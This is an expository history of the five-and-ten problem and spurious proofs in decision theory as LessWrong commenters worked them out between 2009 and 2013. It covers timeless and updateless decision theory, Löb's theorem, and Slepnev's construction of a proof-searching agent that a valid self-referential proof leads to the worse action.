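# How LessWrong Commenters Found the Five-and-Ten Problem and Spurious Proofs, 2009–2013

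## The decision theories, the logic and the forum

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If the agent is a computer program that reads its own source code and chooses by proving theorems about the results of each choice, it can validly prove that taking the $10 would leave it with less, and then take the $5 because of that proof. A small group of commenters on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, worked this out between 2009 and 2013.

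The proof contains no mistake, and more thought does not help the agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the error stable for this reason in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. The commenters came across the paradox while looking for a decision theory precise enough to write as a program. They thought that both of the theories philosophers offered gave wrong answers.

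### Newcomb's problem and the older theories

In Newcomb's problem, a superintelligent Predictor sets two boxes before a player. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only box B. Before the player chooses, the Predictor puts the million in box B if it expects the player to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. It has played a thousand such games and predicted correctly every time. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) recounts in *Timeless Decision Theory* that the dispute that followed split the field into evidential and causal camps.

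An evidential decision theorist picks the action that would be the best news. If p is the chance that the Predictor is right, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000, so the evidential theorist takes only box B when p exceeds 0.5005. A causal decision theorist considers only what the action can cause. Because the contents of box B are already fixed, taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if B is empty. The causal theorist therefore takes both boxes, and gets $1,000 if the Predictor is right.

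Causal theorists reply that the Predictor pays people for being irrational, as an eccentric might pay them to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because the Predictor pays for a decision, whatever reasoning led to it, so a player who chooses one box through good reasoning also gets the million. He also noted that a causal decision theorist who could commit to a choice before the Predictor's visit would commit to taking one box. This matters to anyone designing a program that can modify itself, since a program built on causal decision theory would have reason to rewrite its decision rule before the game began.

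So far the evidential theorist looks better, but Yudkowsky illustrates the case against evidential theory with another puzzle, about chewing gum. Of people who chew gum, 90% die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. But a gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among non-carriers, 8% and 11% do. Chewing gum lowers the risk in both groups, but deciding to chew is bad news because the people who do so are usually carriers. An evidential theorist therefore seems bound to refuse gum even though it would help. Some evidential theorists respond with what they call the tickle defense, but its proponents believe that it leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The group wanted a rule under which an agent would take one box and chew gum.

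### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky's candidate was timeless decision theory (TDT). In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post of 19 August 2009, Yudkowsky (2009) says that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the computation it implements, wherever anything runs or simulates that computation. He illustrates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, each multiplying 123 by 456. Under the standard rules for causal diagrams, someone who knows the exact physical state of both machines should treat any remaining doubt about one display as independent of doubt about the other. But anyone who learns that the Mars display reads 56,088 will conclude that the Venus display does too. The diagram therefore needs an extra node for the result of the multiplication, with both displays downstream of it. TDT adds a similar node for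 the agent's own decision procedure and answers "what if" questions by setting that node directly and tracing the effects. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction and the choice both depend on the node, so setting it to "one box" also fills box B. In the chewing-gum problem, the gene does not depend on the node, so the agent chews the gum.

Wei Dai published his own proposal a little earlier, remarking that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) describes an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code S and an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The world is also a program, or a list of candidate programs, and it runs S at some point. For each possible output, the agent estimates how those programs would run if S returned it, then returns the output with the highest expected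 utility. The agent never discards the programs that its input appears to exclude, which is why the theory was later named updateless decision theory (UDT). In its settled form, UDT picks the best mapping from inputs to actions, judged without first updating on the input received. In Wei Dai's first example, an agent holds $100 and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays ends with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always ends with $100. A UDT agent therefore pays on heads, while an agent that first updates on seeing heads keeps its $100.

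Both proposals left the same part unspecified. Yudkowsky thought that TDT, with the diagram drawn correctly, would solve 95% of the problems of this family that he had seen in the literature, but conceded that he could not yet say how to draw the diagram when computations reason about other computations. Wei Dai left the task of working out consequences to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and listed the treatment of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. A working program has to specify this part. Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 agent searched for proofs, and Gary Drescher's objection about what an agent can infer from its own choices then became hard to ignore.

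### What if I did otherwise?

In ordinary decision theory, the agent has a function from actions to payoffs and picks the action with the highest payoff. Demski and Garrabrant compare this agent to a video game player, who is outside the game, can hold all of it in mind, and never needs to think about themselves. An agent inside its own world has no such function. Its action is a fact about that world, determined by its code, which the agent can read.

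Suppose the agent works out that it will take the $5. If it uses probabilities to evaluate taking the $10, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $10. That is the probability of taking the $10 and getting the outcome, divided by the probability of taking the $10. Both numbers are zero, so the result is undefined.

With logic in place of probability, the trouble is a surplus of answers. The logician's "if P then Q", or material implication, is false in one case only, when P is true and Q is false. Whenever P is false the whole statement is true, whatever Q may be. Take an agent that in fact takes the $5 and gets $5:

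| Statement | "I take the $10" | "I get" the stated sum | Whole statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| If I take the $10, I get $10 | false | false | true |
| If I take the $10, I get $0 | false | false | true |

Both lines are true, but they recommend opposite actions. Somebody who asks what would have happened with the $10 wants the first line, not the second. They are asking for a logical counterfactual, a statement of what would follow if a fixed computation returned a different output from the one it actually returns. This is stranger than most hypotheticals. The sun could have gone out last night without violating arithmetic, but a program whose code yields "5" can no more yield "10" than seven can be even. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not cover logical counterfactuals.

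The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives two informal versions of how this might mislead an agent. In one, the agent reasons that it always maximizes money, so if it chose the $5, the $5 would have to be the larger sum. It therefore chooses the $5. In the other, the agent is sure that it will never choose the $5. "I choose the $5" is then a false statement, which implies any payoff, including a million dollars, so the agent chooses the $5 expecting to get a million.

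The agent in each version starts from a belief about itself (that it always maximizes money, or that it will never take the $5) that its own action then shows to be false. One could fairly object that an agent with only true beliefs would be safe. According to the wiki entry, whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it can deduce about itself. The group eventually discovered a version in which every statement the agent proves is true.

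### Löb's theorem, soundness and consistency

That case rests on a theorem which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it is rich enough to express statements about what programs do and about what Peano arithmetic itself can prove. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem is then

□(□P → P) → □P

or, in words: if the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P.

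Löb's theorem shows that a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only if it can also prove P. A good proof system therefore cannot prove this statement for every P, though one might expect it to. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove the harmless-sounding statement "if 2 = 1 is provable, then 2 = 1" unless it also proves that 2 = 1.

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □C → C from its own axioms also proves C. The theorem does not justify inferring C when someone merely assumes □C → C, though it is easy to misread it that way. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky's introduction for LessWrong readers, ends with a puzzle based on this misreading. The puzzle restates the theorem as the plain implication "(□C → C) → C", which by the rules of material implication gives "if C is not provable, then C". Since nobody can prove that 2 = 1, it would follow that 2 = 1.

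Löb's theorem creates a problem for an agent that acts on proofs, because a proof about what the agent does can cause the agent to do it. The LessWrong wiki's entry on spurious counterfactuals illustrates this with an agent that may go left or right. If the agent were certain of going left, "if I went right, I would lose 10" would be true for it by material implication, and so it would go left. Let P be the statement that the agent goes left. If the proof system can establish "if P is provable, then P", then by Löb's theorem it proves P, even if the agent has no prior knowledge of its choice. The low value for going right is a spurious counterfactual, provable only because the agent does not go right.

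A proof system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, since the two halves of a contradiction cannot both be true, but a consistent system can prove false statements. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". An inconsistent system is useless to an agent because, as a commenter on *Pitfalls with proofs* observes, it can prove everything, including that the agent takes each of two incompatible actions. The five-and-ten problem, however, can arise even in a sound system. If an agent takes the $5, "If I take the $10, I get $0" is true as a material implication, so a sound system may prove it. Better axioms or more careful checking of proofs would therefore not solve the problem.

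### LessWrong and the people in the threads

Cato Unbound's author biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes LessWrong as a group blog for developing "the art of human rationality" with mathematical models and findings from brain science. Members published posts and replied to them in threaded comments, so two people could have a long technical exchange without interrupting other discussions. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and could see the top-scoring comments first. When Wei Dai recommended the site to subscribers of an older mailing list in 2010, he mentioned the voting, the threading and what he called fairly strict standards of clarity and logic as advantages.

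One public thread gives an idea of how few people took part in these discussions, with about five people commenting. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012), a short argument that Slepnev posted under that username on 25 March 2012, drew 43 comments, with scores from 8 down to −3. Slepnev wrote 16 of them, and gRR wrote 13, mostly in one long exchange with him. Only three other usernames appear, though four comments no longer carry a name.

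Some of the same people also belonged to a private mailing list, decision-theory-workshop, where some of the ideas appeared before anyone posted them publicly. Members mentioned gaps of weeks or a month between messages.

Yudkowsky is the only main participant whose paid work plainly covered the subject. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Interview notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) list him as one of the institute's four full-time employees, at about $80,000 a year. The institute also housed visiting fellows who, according to a comment in the notes, were "formalizing and Revising Updateless Decision Theory", so people also worked on UDT outside the forum.

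Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, as Slepnev acknowledges at the start of *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. According to an August 2013 interview with MIRI, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, she had a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Vienna and worked at Bristol University on mathematical models of human and animal behaviour. She studied decision algorithms in her spare time, though by then she had attended two of MIRI's research workshops.

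Drescher had published on decision theory before LessWrong existed. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper cites a 2006 work of his among the alternatives to causal and evidential theory. On the forum he wrote under his own name, and LessWrong's *2010 Articles*, an index of that year's posts, includes his "A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)". Wei Dai attended a small decision-theory workshop at the Singularity Institute in 2010 by invitation. Vladimir Nesov contributed to UDT from the start, and Yudkowsky's August 2009 post credits the theory to "Nesov and Dai". It is harder to say what Wei Dai, Nesov and Slepnev did for a living in those years. LessWrong bylines gave only a username, so readers could not use them to judge an argument by its author's profession.

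## How the objection arose in the threads of 2009 and 2010

### Drescher's objection

Yudkowsky posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* on 19 August 2009, and by the following evening Gary Drescher had raised the problem in a comment. Drescher described an agent that knows facts about the world and itself, draws inferences from them, and takes the action that implies the facts it likes best. He wrote that such an agent often ends up in a contradiction unless it is restricted further. Yudkowsky quoted the passage and wrote such a long answer that he published it as a separate post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). A comment from the evening of 20 August already links to that post.

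Suppose the agent can take any of the actions A1 to A7, and each action is worth its own number. The agent looks at A7 first and correctly values it at 7. Then it turns to A6:

1. Suppose I choose A6.
2. I am a utility maximizer, so I never choose an action when a better one is available.
3. A7 is available and is worth 7.
4. Therefore A6 is worth at least 7.

But A6 is worth 6. Drescher correctly called the inference sound. The problem is the supposition in line 1, which is false because a utility maximizer will not choose A6. Once the agent has derived both "A6 is worth 6" and "A6 is worth at least 7" from that supposition, ordinary logic allows any conclusion about A6, including that it is worth a million.

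Drescher's example stops at the contradiction, and his agent does not go on to take A6. He used the example to argue that an agent weighing an action has to ignore some of what it knows, and that a decision theory must specify which facts to ignore. In the "metacircular" decision theory he proposed, the agent makes this choice itself. It looks for the set of facts to ignore that would lead to the best outcome, and repeats the search until its answer stops changing.

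Yudkowsky doubted that Drescher's proposal was a complete theory, because the agent already needs some decision theory to work out which omissions are best. If it starts at 7 a.m. with causal decision theory, it will see no benefit in changing how it responds to predictions made before 7 a.m., since it can no longer physically affect them. It would then adopt TDT for everything its code influences after that hour and keep causal decision theory for everything earlier. Drescher soon conceded that he had specified the proposal hastily and that it was too simple-minded to be correct.

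Another commenter asked whether logicians had already solved the problem. Relevance logics, which Anderson, Belnap and others developed, do not let a contradiction imply everything. Such a logic would keep the agent from concluding that A6 is worth a million. It would probably still let the agent reach line 4, because the supposition and the fact about maximizing are both directly relevant to what A6 is worth.

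### Cutting the inference out of a causal graph

The agent can't simply be forbidden to infer anything from a supposed choice, because it needs such an inference to solve Newcomb's problem. There it has to reason that if it takes one box, the Predictor will have filled that box. A good reply to Drescher has to block the inference about A6 and keep the one about the box.

Yudkowsky's reply relied on the standard treatment of causal graphs, which he credited to Judea Pearl and others. Each node in such a graph gets its value from its parents and some background uncertainty. To work out what would happen if a node had a different value, one deletes the equation that normally sets it, puts in the new value, and recalculates only the nodes downstream. Yudkowsky called this surgery. Someone who learns from a reliable source that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy will conclude that somebody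 else did. But on the usual causal model, if Oswald had not fired, nobody would have shot Kennedy.

TDT performs this surgery on the output of the agent's own decision computation. Yudkowsky's formula tells the agent to choose the action A that maximizes

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over outcomes O, and U(O) is the utility of an outcome. The arrow □→ means "if this were so, that would be so" and has nothing to do with the □ of provability. The agent's comparison of utilities lies upstream of its output. When the agent sets the output to A6, it learns nothing about that comparison, and A6 is still worth 6. The Predictor's choice lies downstream, so the agent recalculates it.

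The agent may even have to recalculate facts it already knows. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying of thirst in the desert and will take them to the city only if the driver expects them to pay $100 on arrival. Once in the city, the passenger knows the rescue has happened. Yudkowsky held that both evidential and causal theorists would then keep the $100, so a driver who predicted this accurately would have left them in the desert. A TDT agent reasons that if its computation had yielded "don't pay", the driver would have left it behind, so it pays.

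Given a correct graph, the reply meets both requirements, and Drescher agreed that TDT does not make the mistake about A6. But the reply doesn't explain how a program would draw the graph. Yudkowsky acknowledged that machines could learn only small causal networks, and later in the thread he called the step that invents the graph "still magic". This is a serious gap for a program that studies its own code, because mathematical facts have no order like the order in time that usually helps show which of two physical events is upstream of the other. The worth of A7 and the agent's output both follow from the same code, and the surgery works only if somebody has already decided which depends on the other.

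### Substituting the action into the world program

Wei Dai did not think that his own theory needed a graph. In his reply he wrote Drescher's problem as a small world program, in which S is the agent's decision algorithm:

```
P():
    action  = S("the value of action Ai is simply i")
    utility = the number of that action
```

To evaluate A6, the agent replaces the call to S with "return A6" and works out how the program would run, which gives 6. It does the same for A7 and gets 7. Wei Dai wrote that S would not infer that A6 must be worth at least 7, because it "is simply not programmed to think that". He later added to the comment that this assumed the "mathematical intuition" component worked by substitution. He had left that component unspecified in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

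The method gives the right answer here because the program calls S once, explicitly. Yudkowsky pointed out that the real world has no such clean boundary. The transistors in the agent's computer exert a slight gravitational pull on everything outside it, and their states depend on a calculation that the agent has not finished. He granted that an agent wholly outside its world, knowing everything else about it, would not need causal graphs. But even that agent would have to treat its uncertainty about its own output in a way that stopped it from concluding that A6 was better than A7. If the agent briefly lost its memory and then learned on good authority that it had chosen A6, it should conclude that A6 was better, but it must not conclude this while it is still deciding.

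Wei Dai returned to the question after reading a paper by Pearl. He now wanted the agent to assume, while predicting the results of A6, that A6 had the higher expected utility. If a very similar agent is about to face the same decision, a good prediction should have that agent choosing A6 too, and the assumption helps to produce that prediction. After the prediction, the program discards the assumption and calculates the utility separately. The false conclusion therefore appears only inside a subroutine, where it can do no harm.

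Somebody asked why the agent would bother to predict anything if it already "knew" that A6 was best. The answer, apparently Wei Dai's, was that this anthropomorphized the procedure, which had no step that would make the program stop and ask that question. That is a fair answer for a program that follows fixed steps, but it does not show how a program should find all the places where its choice matters. In the 2010 thread under Slepnev's post, a commenter who appears to be Vladimir Nesov gave a case where substitution fails. The world program might contain two differently written programs, both equivalent to the agent, and no copy of the agent's own code. The agent then has nothing to replace, although its choice determines what both programs return. An agent that can prove the three programs equivalent will notice the connection.

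### Keeping the simulated agent's beliefs separate

Another commenter, whose name the thread no longer shows, thought the problem came from confusing the simulated agent's beliefs with the real agent's. When an agent simulates itself choosing A6, the simulated agent may well believe that A6 is best, but the real agent has no reason to agree. Similarly, somebody who simulates a sheet of paper with "1+1=3" written on it does not come to believe that 1+1=3. The real agent can let every simulated version of itself conclude whatever it likes, apply its own utility function to the results, and choose A7.

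The commenter compared this to the distinction between using a statement and mentioning it. Someone, probably Yudkowsky, replied that the idea was one possible approach but wanted formal rules for what counts as use and what counts as mention when the agent infers facts about the world. The objection is strong because the agent cannot ignore everything it learns in the simulation: it has to keep the fact that box B is full while discarding the belief that A6 is best.

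The suggestion also works only if there is a separate simulated agent to hold the mistaken belief. In Drescher's example, the real agent draws the conclusion itself by reasoning from a supposition. Likewise, an agent that searches for proofs has one set of axioms, so whatever it derives about A6 from them is its own conclusion.

Drescher replied to Yudkowsky that the A6 case was a simple illustration of the need to specify what an agent holds fixed when it imagines another choice. He added that different specifications give different kinds of counterfactual. In these terms, Yudkowsky held fixed whatever was upstream of the output, and Wei Dai held fixed the rest of the world program.

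### The dollar version and the name

The money-maximizing agent in LessWrong's wiki entry reasons in much the same way as Drescher's agent, with $5 in place of A6 and $10 in place of A7, but it then acts on the inference, which Drescher's agent does not do. The entry uses a second name, the "heavy ghost problem", for the version in which the agent starts out knowing that it will not take one of the options.

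By the end of 2013, people at MIRI were using the name "5-and-10 problem". *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013), a short note from a December workshop, refers to "what is called the '5-and-10 problem'". In Fallenstein's version, the agent tries to prove a utility for each of two actions, called 5 and 10. She wrote that the agent could, without obvious inconsistency, prove that action 10 yields utility 1 and therefore take action 5, which makes the proved statement vacuously true. Unlike Drescher's agent, this one does not need to start by assuming that it maximizes utility. It only has to compare what it has proved about each action.

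The note links to a comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, apparently as the source of the problem. Drescher's comment is the obvious candidate, since he raised the objection under that post. However, the link gives only a comment number, which doesn't establish that the comment is his or that it mentions dollars. The idea clearly goes back to August 2009, but it is uncertain who first put it in terms of $5 and $10, or when. Slepnev's post of August 2010 numbers the actions 1 and 2 and does not use the problem's name.

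Drescher had been thinking about such questions for longer. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates the publication of his book *Good and Real* to 5 May 2006. In it he tried to explain choice in a deterministic world through what he called a subjunctive relation between an action and its results, which LessWrong readers later found hard to make precise. In the 2009 thread he rated TDT as more promising than any of his own efforts, "past and pending". Neither he nor Yudkowsky traced the A6 example to the book in that exchange, so August 2009 is the earliest date the threads support for the idea, though Drescher may have had it before then.

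### Slepnev's agent

A year later Vladimir Slepnev described an agent that a programmer could, in principle, write. He first sent the idea to the decision-theory-workshop mailing list, then posted it as a comment on LessWrong. At the request of two readers, he expanded it into Slepnev (2010), *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which appeared on 12 August 2010. He claimed credit only for the formalization, saying it built on an idea of Nesov's, which built on UDT, which built on TDT.

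In his setup, `world()` is a program that returns a utility, and `agent()` is a program that returns a number standing for an action. The world program calls the agent program somewhere along the way. The agent can read the source code of both, and neither contains any randomness. It works roughly as follows:

```
agent():
    results = empty list
    for each valid proof up to a maximum length:
        if it proves "agent() = A implies world() = U":
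            add (A, U) to results
    return the A that appears with the largest U
```

For Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking only box B and action 2 be taking both boxes. The world program is then:

```
world():
    box_A = 1000
    box_B = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1000000
    if agent() = 2: return box_A + box_B
    otherwise:      return box_B
```

The program calls `agent()` once to determine whether box B is full and again to determine which boxes the player takes. Both calls must return the same number. If that number is 2, box B is empty and the program returns 1,000. If it is 1, box B is full and the program returns 1,000,000. The agent can prove both implications in a few lines without looking at its own code. Action 1 has the larger utility, so the agent takes one box and gets the million.

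The proposal uses no causal graph, and the agent does not need to find and replace the calls to itself. A commenter worried that two identical agents playing against each other would simulate each other forever. Slepnev answered that the agent never runs the world program, but goes through a finite list of possible proofs and then stops. He suggested that it could return zero or a random action if it finds no useful proof.

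Since the agent takes one box, "agent() = 2" is false, so the implication about taking both boxes is true whatever utility it gives. Slepnev knew this was odd and advised his readers to go over the explanation more than once. The agent compares several implications and takes the action in the one with the largest utility, so all the others begin with something that does not happen. In this sense the agent can consider what it "could" do even though its code already determines what it will do.

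### Why easy proofs protect the agent

The obvious danger is a false lead. Perhaps the agent could prove that taking one box yields nothing, and therefore take both. In the comments, a reader set out an argument that this cannot happen in Newcomb's problem. It runs as follows, with x as the action that the agent takes and y as the other one:

1. The agent finds the two easy proofs, that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and that action 2 yields 1,000.
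2. Because the agent took x, the largest utility it proved for x is at least as large as the largest it proved for y.
3. It proved only one utility for x. The agent really does take x, so two different utilities would amount to a contradiction in the proof system.
4. It also proved only one utility for y. If it had proved two, it could prove that taking y leads to a contradiction. It could then prove that y yields any utility at all, including one larger than the utility of x, and it would have taken y instead.
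5. The two easy results are therefore the only ones, and the agent takes action 1.

Suppose, for example, that the agent also had a proof that taking one box yields 0. It would combine this with the easy proof that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and derive that taking one box is impossible. It could then prove that taking one box yields 2,000,000, and would take one box because of that proof. But the world program would then return 1,000,000, so the proof system would have proved a falsehood and contradicted itself. If the system is consistent, no proof that taking one box yields 0 can exist.

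The reader did not mention the limit on proof length, but the argument works only if that limit leaves some room. Combining two conflicting proofs takes extra lines, so step 4 fails if the limit allows the two proofs but not their combination. The argument also depends on the easy proof about action 1, because if every proof of the true result were too long for the agent to find, a misleading proof about action 1 would not contradict anything the agent had proved. The argument therefore covers Newcomb's problem and other worlds where the agent can quickly prove the right result for each action. Slepnev's 2012 example involved a different way of handling proofs.

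Another reader asked why the agent could not follow the same argument itself. It would then prove that it will not take both boxes, and could derive any utility it liked for taking both. The reader found the answer before anyone else replied. The argument rules out further proofs only if the proof system is consistent, and the agent cannot prove that its own system is consistent. Slepnev similarly argued elsewhere in the thread that to prove it will take a particular action, the agent would have to rule out every proof of a higher utility for another action, which means assuming that its proof checker is consistent.

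This also explains why Drescher's objection doesn't normally apply to Slepnev's agent. Drescher's agent knew that it was a utility maximizer. Slepnev's agent does maximize over the results it proves, but it normally cannot prove that its choice will be the best one, so it cannot use that as a premise. This ignorance about itself has much the same effect as the graph surgery Yudkowsky had used to block the inference.

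A newcomer to the site later rewrote the setup as a list of axioms that included the missing premise, that the agent never takes an action that yields less than another. The axioms imply that the agent does not take both boxes. But then "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion" is true as a material implication. A billion is more than a million, so by the same axiom the agent does not take one box either, and the axioms contradict each other. The newcomer could not see why an agent should not know that it maximizes utility. Another commenter replied that it can know this, but cannot use the knowledge while it works out how the outcome depends on its decision.

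### True statements that mislead

One comment in the thread, apparently by Benja Fallenstein, went further than the others. Slepnev later acknowledged her as the first to see the problem with spurious proofs. She began by pointing out that the agent's success doesn't show what would have happened if it had acted differently. If the agent proves that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 1,000, it will take action 2 and get 1,000, but nothing in the argument shows that it would have got 5 by taking action 1. That implication has a clear meaning inside the algorithm, as something the proof search found, but not outside it.

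Fallenstein did not think this mattered for an agent that only searches for proofs. She doubted that anyone could construct a world in which such an agent would intuitively fail to optimize, unless the world was so complicated that the proofs became too long. She thought the trouble would begin when probabilities replaced proofs. An agent with limited time can prove very little about a complicated world, so a designer might give it a function that assigns a probability to each logical statement, which the agent would use to calculate the expected utility of each action. To choose a good function, the designer might test how much probability each candidate assigns to false statements. Fallenstein had once thought this test might be enough.

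Her counterexample is a world that returns 1,000 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 otherwise. The designer has chosen a function that assigns 99% to each of these statements:

| Statement with 99% probability | Does the agent take this action? | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes action 1, the utility is 1 | No | True, because the first half is false |
| If the agent takes action 2, the utility is 5 | Yes | True, because the world does return 5 |

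The agent sees one action valued at about 1 and another at about 5, takes the second, and gets 5. If it had taken action 1, it would have received 1,000, the first statement would have been false, and the designer's test would have exposed the function. But the function steers the agent away from action 1, so the statement is true.

The size of the error depends on where the function puts the remaining 1%, which the comment does not specify. If it all goes on the correct utility for action 1, that action has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, and the agent chooses correctly. With 99.9% instead of 99%, the expected utility of action 1 falls to just under 2, while that of action 2 is still almost 5, and the agent chooses wrongly wherever the remainder goes. The example therefore needs a function that is more confident or that puts the remaining probability on low utilities,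 and either is easy to assume of a function that its author calls "evil".

The comment also treats different utilities for the same action as mutually exclusive, so that their probabilities can sum to one. This is right only for the action the agent takes. For the other action, "the utility is 1" and "the utility is 1,000" are both true as material implications, so penalizing false statements does not steer the function toward the useful one.

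A commenter, apparently Slepnev, replied that Wei Dai's mathematical intuition module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", because a true statement need not be provable. In the Newcomb example, "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion" is true, but a consistent agent with enough room in its search never proves it. A module that evaluates statements only by their truth could still accept it. Fallenstein's comment thus located the danger in the use of probabilities, while the proof-searching agent seemed safe except in worlds too complicated for its search.

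## The proof that a valid argument can lead to the worse action

### The requests for an example

By early 2012 Fallenstein had described the danger, but nobody had written down an agent that a valid proof would mislead. In March, orthonormal (2012) returned to the question in *Decision Theories*, which describes a tournament for computer programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest program follows "naive decision theory" and chooses by proving results, much like Slepnev's 2010 agent. Suppose it gets $1 for output a and $10 for output b. It would be consistent for the program to prove that it outputs a, derive "if I output b, I get $0" from that, and output a. The order in which the program looks for proofs can determine whether this happens.

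In the same post, orthonormal suggested that a rival programmer might exploit this weakness on purpose. A commenter, evidently Vladimir Nesov, called the idea very speculative. He could not see how anyone would place a spurious proof ahead of the natural ones, and asked for a sketch of an example. orthonormal proposed hiding a Henkin sentence, which asserts its own provability and is provable by Löb's theorem, in the opponent's code. Nesov asked where the sentence would go and why the agent would believe it.

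These are probably the requests for a formalization that Slepnev mentions in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, though both people may also have asked on the workshop list. The tournament post seems to have included the question too, since one commenter refers to an "open problem" in a note that is no longer there. The post came after another dated 13 March, and a comment elsewhere on the site linked to it on 24 March. Slepnev published his answer on 25 March, so the exchange took place between 13 and 25 March 2012, probably near the end of that period.

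Nesov also supplied the set-up that Slepnev used. He imagined an agent that first checks any proof it is given and accepts the conclusion if the proof is valid. He thought a proof about how the agent reads that same proof would have to be longer than itself, but guessed that some trick of self-reference might get around this obstacle. Slepnev found the trick and posted the result on the workshop list before publishing it, and Nesov then told orthonormal, "So you were right!"

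### The construction

Slepnev began with a version that does not work. The world program U pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent A receives a text P, which is supposed to be a proof:

```
U():
    if A(P) = 1: return 5
    otherwise:   return 10

A(P):
    if P is a correct proof of a statement with
       first half:  "A(P) = a implies U() = u"
       second half: "A(P) ≠ a implies U() ≤ u"
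    then return a
    otherwise:
        choose in some other way
```

Together, the two halves mean that action a yields u and no other action yields more, which sounds like a good definition of the best action. The agent verifies both halves by checking that every line of P follows from the axioms and the earlier lines.

But no text can pass this check. The last line of P must mention A(P), so it must contain all of P plus some other symbols, and no text can contain more than itself. The agent would reject every text and fall back on its other method.

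Slepnev's repair was to add a program Q that produces the proof, and to write Q() wherever the statement had mentioned P. The expression Q() is only a few characters long, however long its output is, so a proof can refer to itself in this way without containing itself. The final version is:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    otherwise:     return 10

A(P):
    if P is a correct proof of a statement with
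       first half:  "A(Q()) = a implies U() = u"
       second half: "A(Q()) ≠ a implies U() ≤ u"
    then return a
    otherwise:
        choose in some other way

Q():
    go through all possible proofs in order
    return the first one that proves X
```

Here X is the statement

"A(Q()) = 1 implies U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 implies U() ≤ 5."

The code of Q refers to X, and X refers to Q. Programmers handle such circular references by quining, a standard technique that lets a program include a description of its own code.

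X says that action 1 is best, which looks plainly false in a world that pays 10 for anything else. Its second half can be true only if A does take action 1, because then "A(Q()) ≠ 1" is false and the implication holds whatever the world pays. The proof that A takes action 1 goes as follows:

1. Suppose that X is provable. Q goes through every proof in order, so it eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it.
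2. A receives this proof and checks it. The proof is valid and has the required form, with a = 1 and u = 5, so A returns 1.
3. Since A(Q()) = 1, U returns 5.
4. The first half of X is now true because both of its parts are true. The second half is true because it starts from a falsehood. So X is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 only trace what three short programs do, and the proof system can trace them too. It therefore proves "if X is provable, then X", or □X → X.
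6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X.
7. Q therefore does find a proof of X, A returns 1, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

Step 5 is unusual because a consistent system cannot prove "if 2 = 1 is provable, then 2 = 1". The step works for X because A takes action 1 when given a proof of X, which makes X true, whereas no program can make 2 equal 1 in response to a proof. The steps never assume that the proof system is consistent or sound, so the system can carry them out without having to prove its own consistency or soundness.

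One commenter asked whether the system must be unsound, since it proves that doing something else would yield no more than 5. The commenter then saw that the agent's own action makes the statement true, and withdrew the comment. The system can also prove the statement that favors the better action, "A(Q()) = 2 implies U() = 10, and A(Q()) ≠ 2 implies U() ≤ 10". The proof takes a few lines from the code of U, because U never returns more than 10. The system therefore proves, without contradicting itself, that each action is best by the test A uses. The agent's action depends on which proof it receives.

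According to Nesov, the failure occurs because Q accepts only a spurious proof, passing over the natural ones, and the agent acts on whatever Q returns. He compared Q's selectivity to motivated skepticism. Löb's theorem guarantees that Q finds a spurious proof rather than searching forever.

The same method works for other actions. If a third action gave a utility of 0, a programmer could write a Q that searches for a proof of "A(Q()) = 3 implies U() = 0, and A(Q()) ≠ 3 implies U() ≤ 0", and the agent would take the third action. The system does not prove two incompatible actions at once, because the statement for each action concerns what the agent does with the output of one particular Q. A reply in *Pitfalls with proofs* makes a similar point about an agent shown a proof, saying that the statement at issue is only about what the agent does when someone presents that specific proof.

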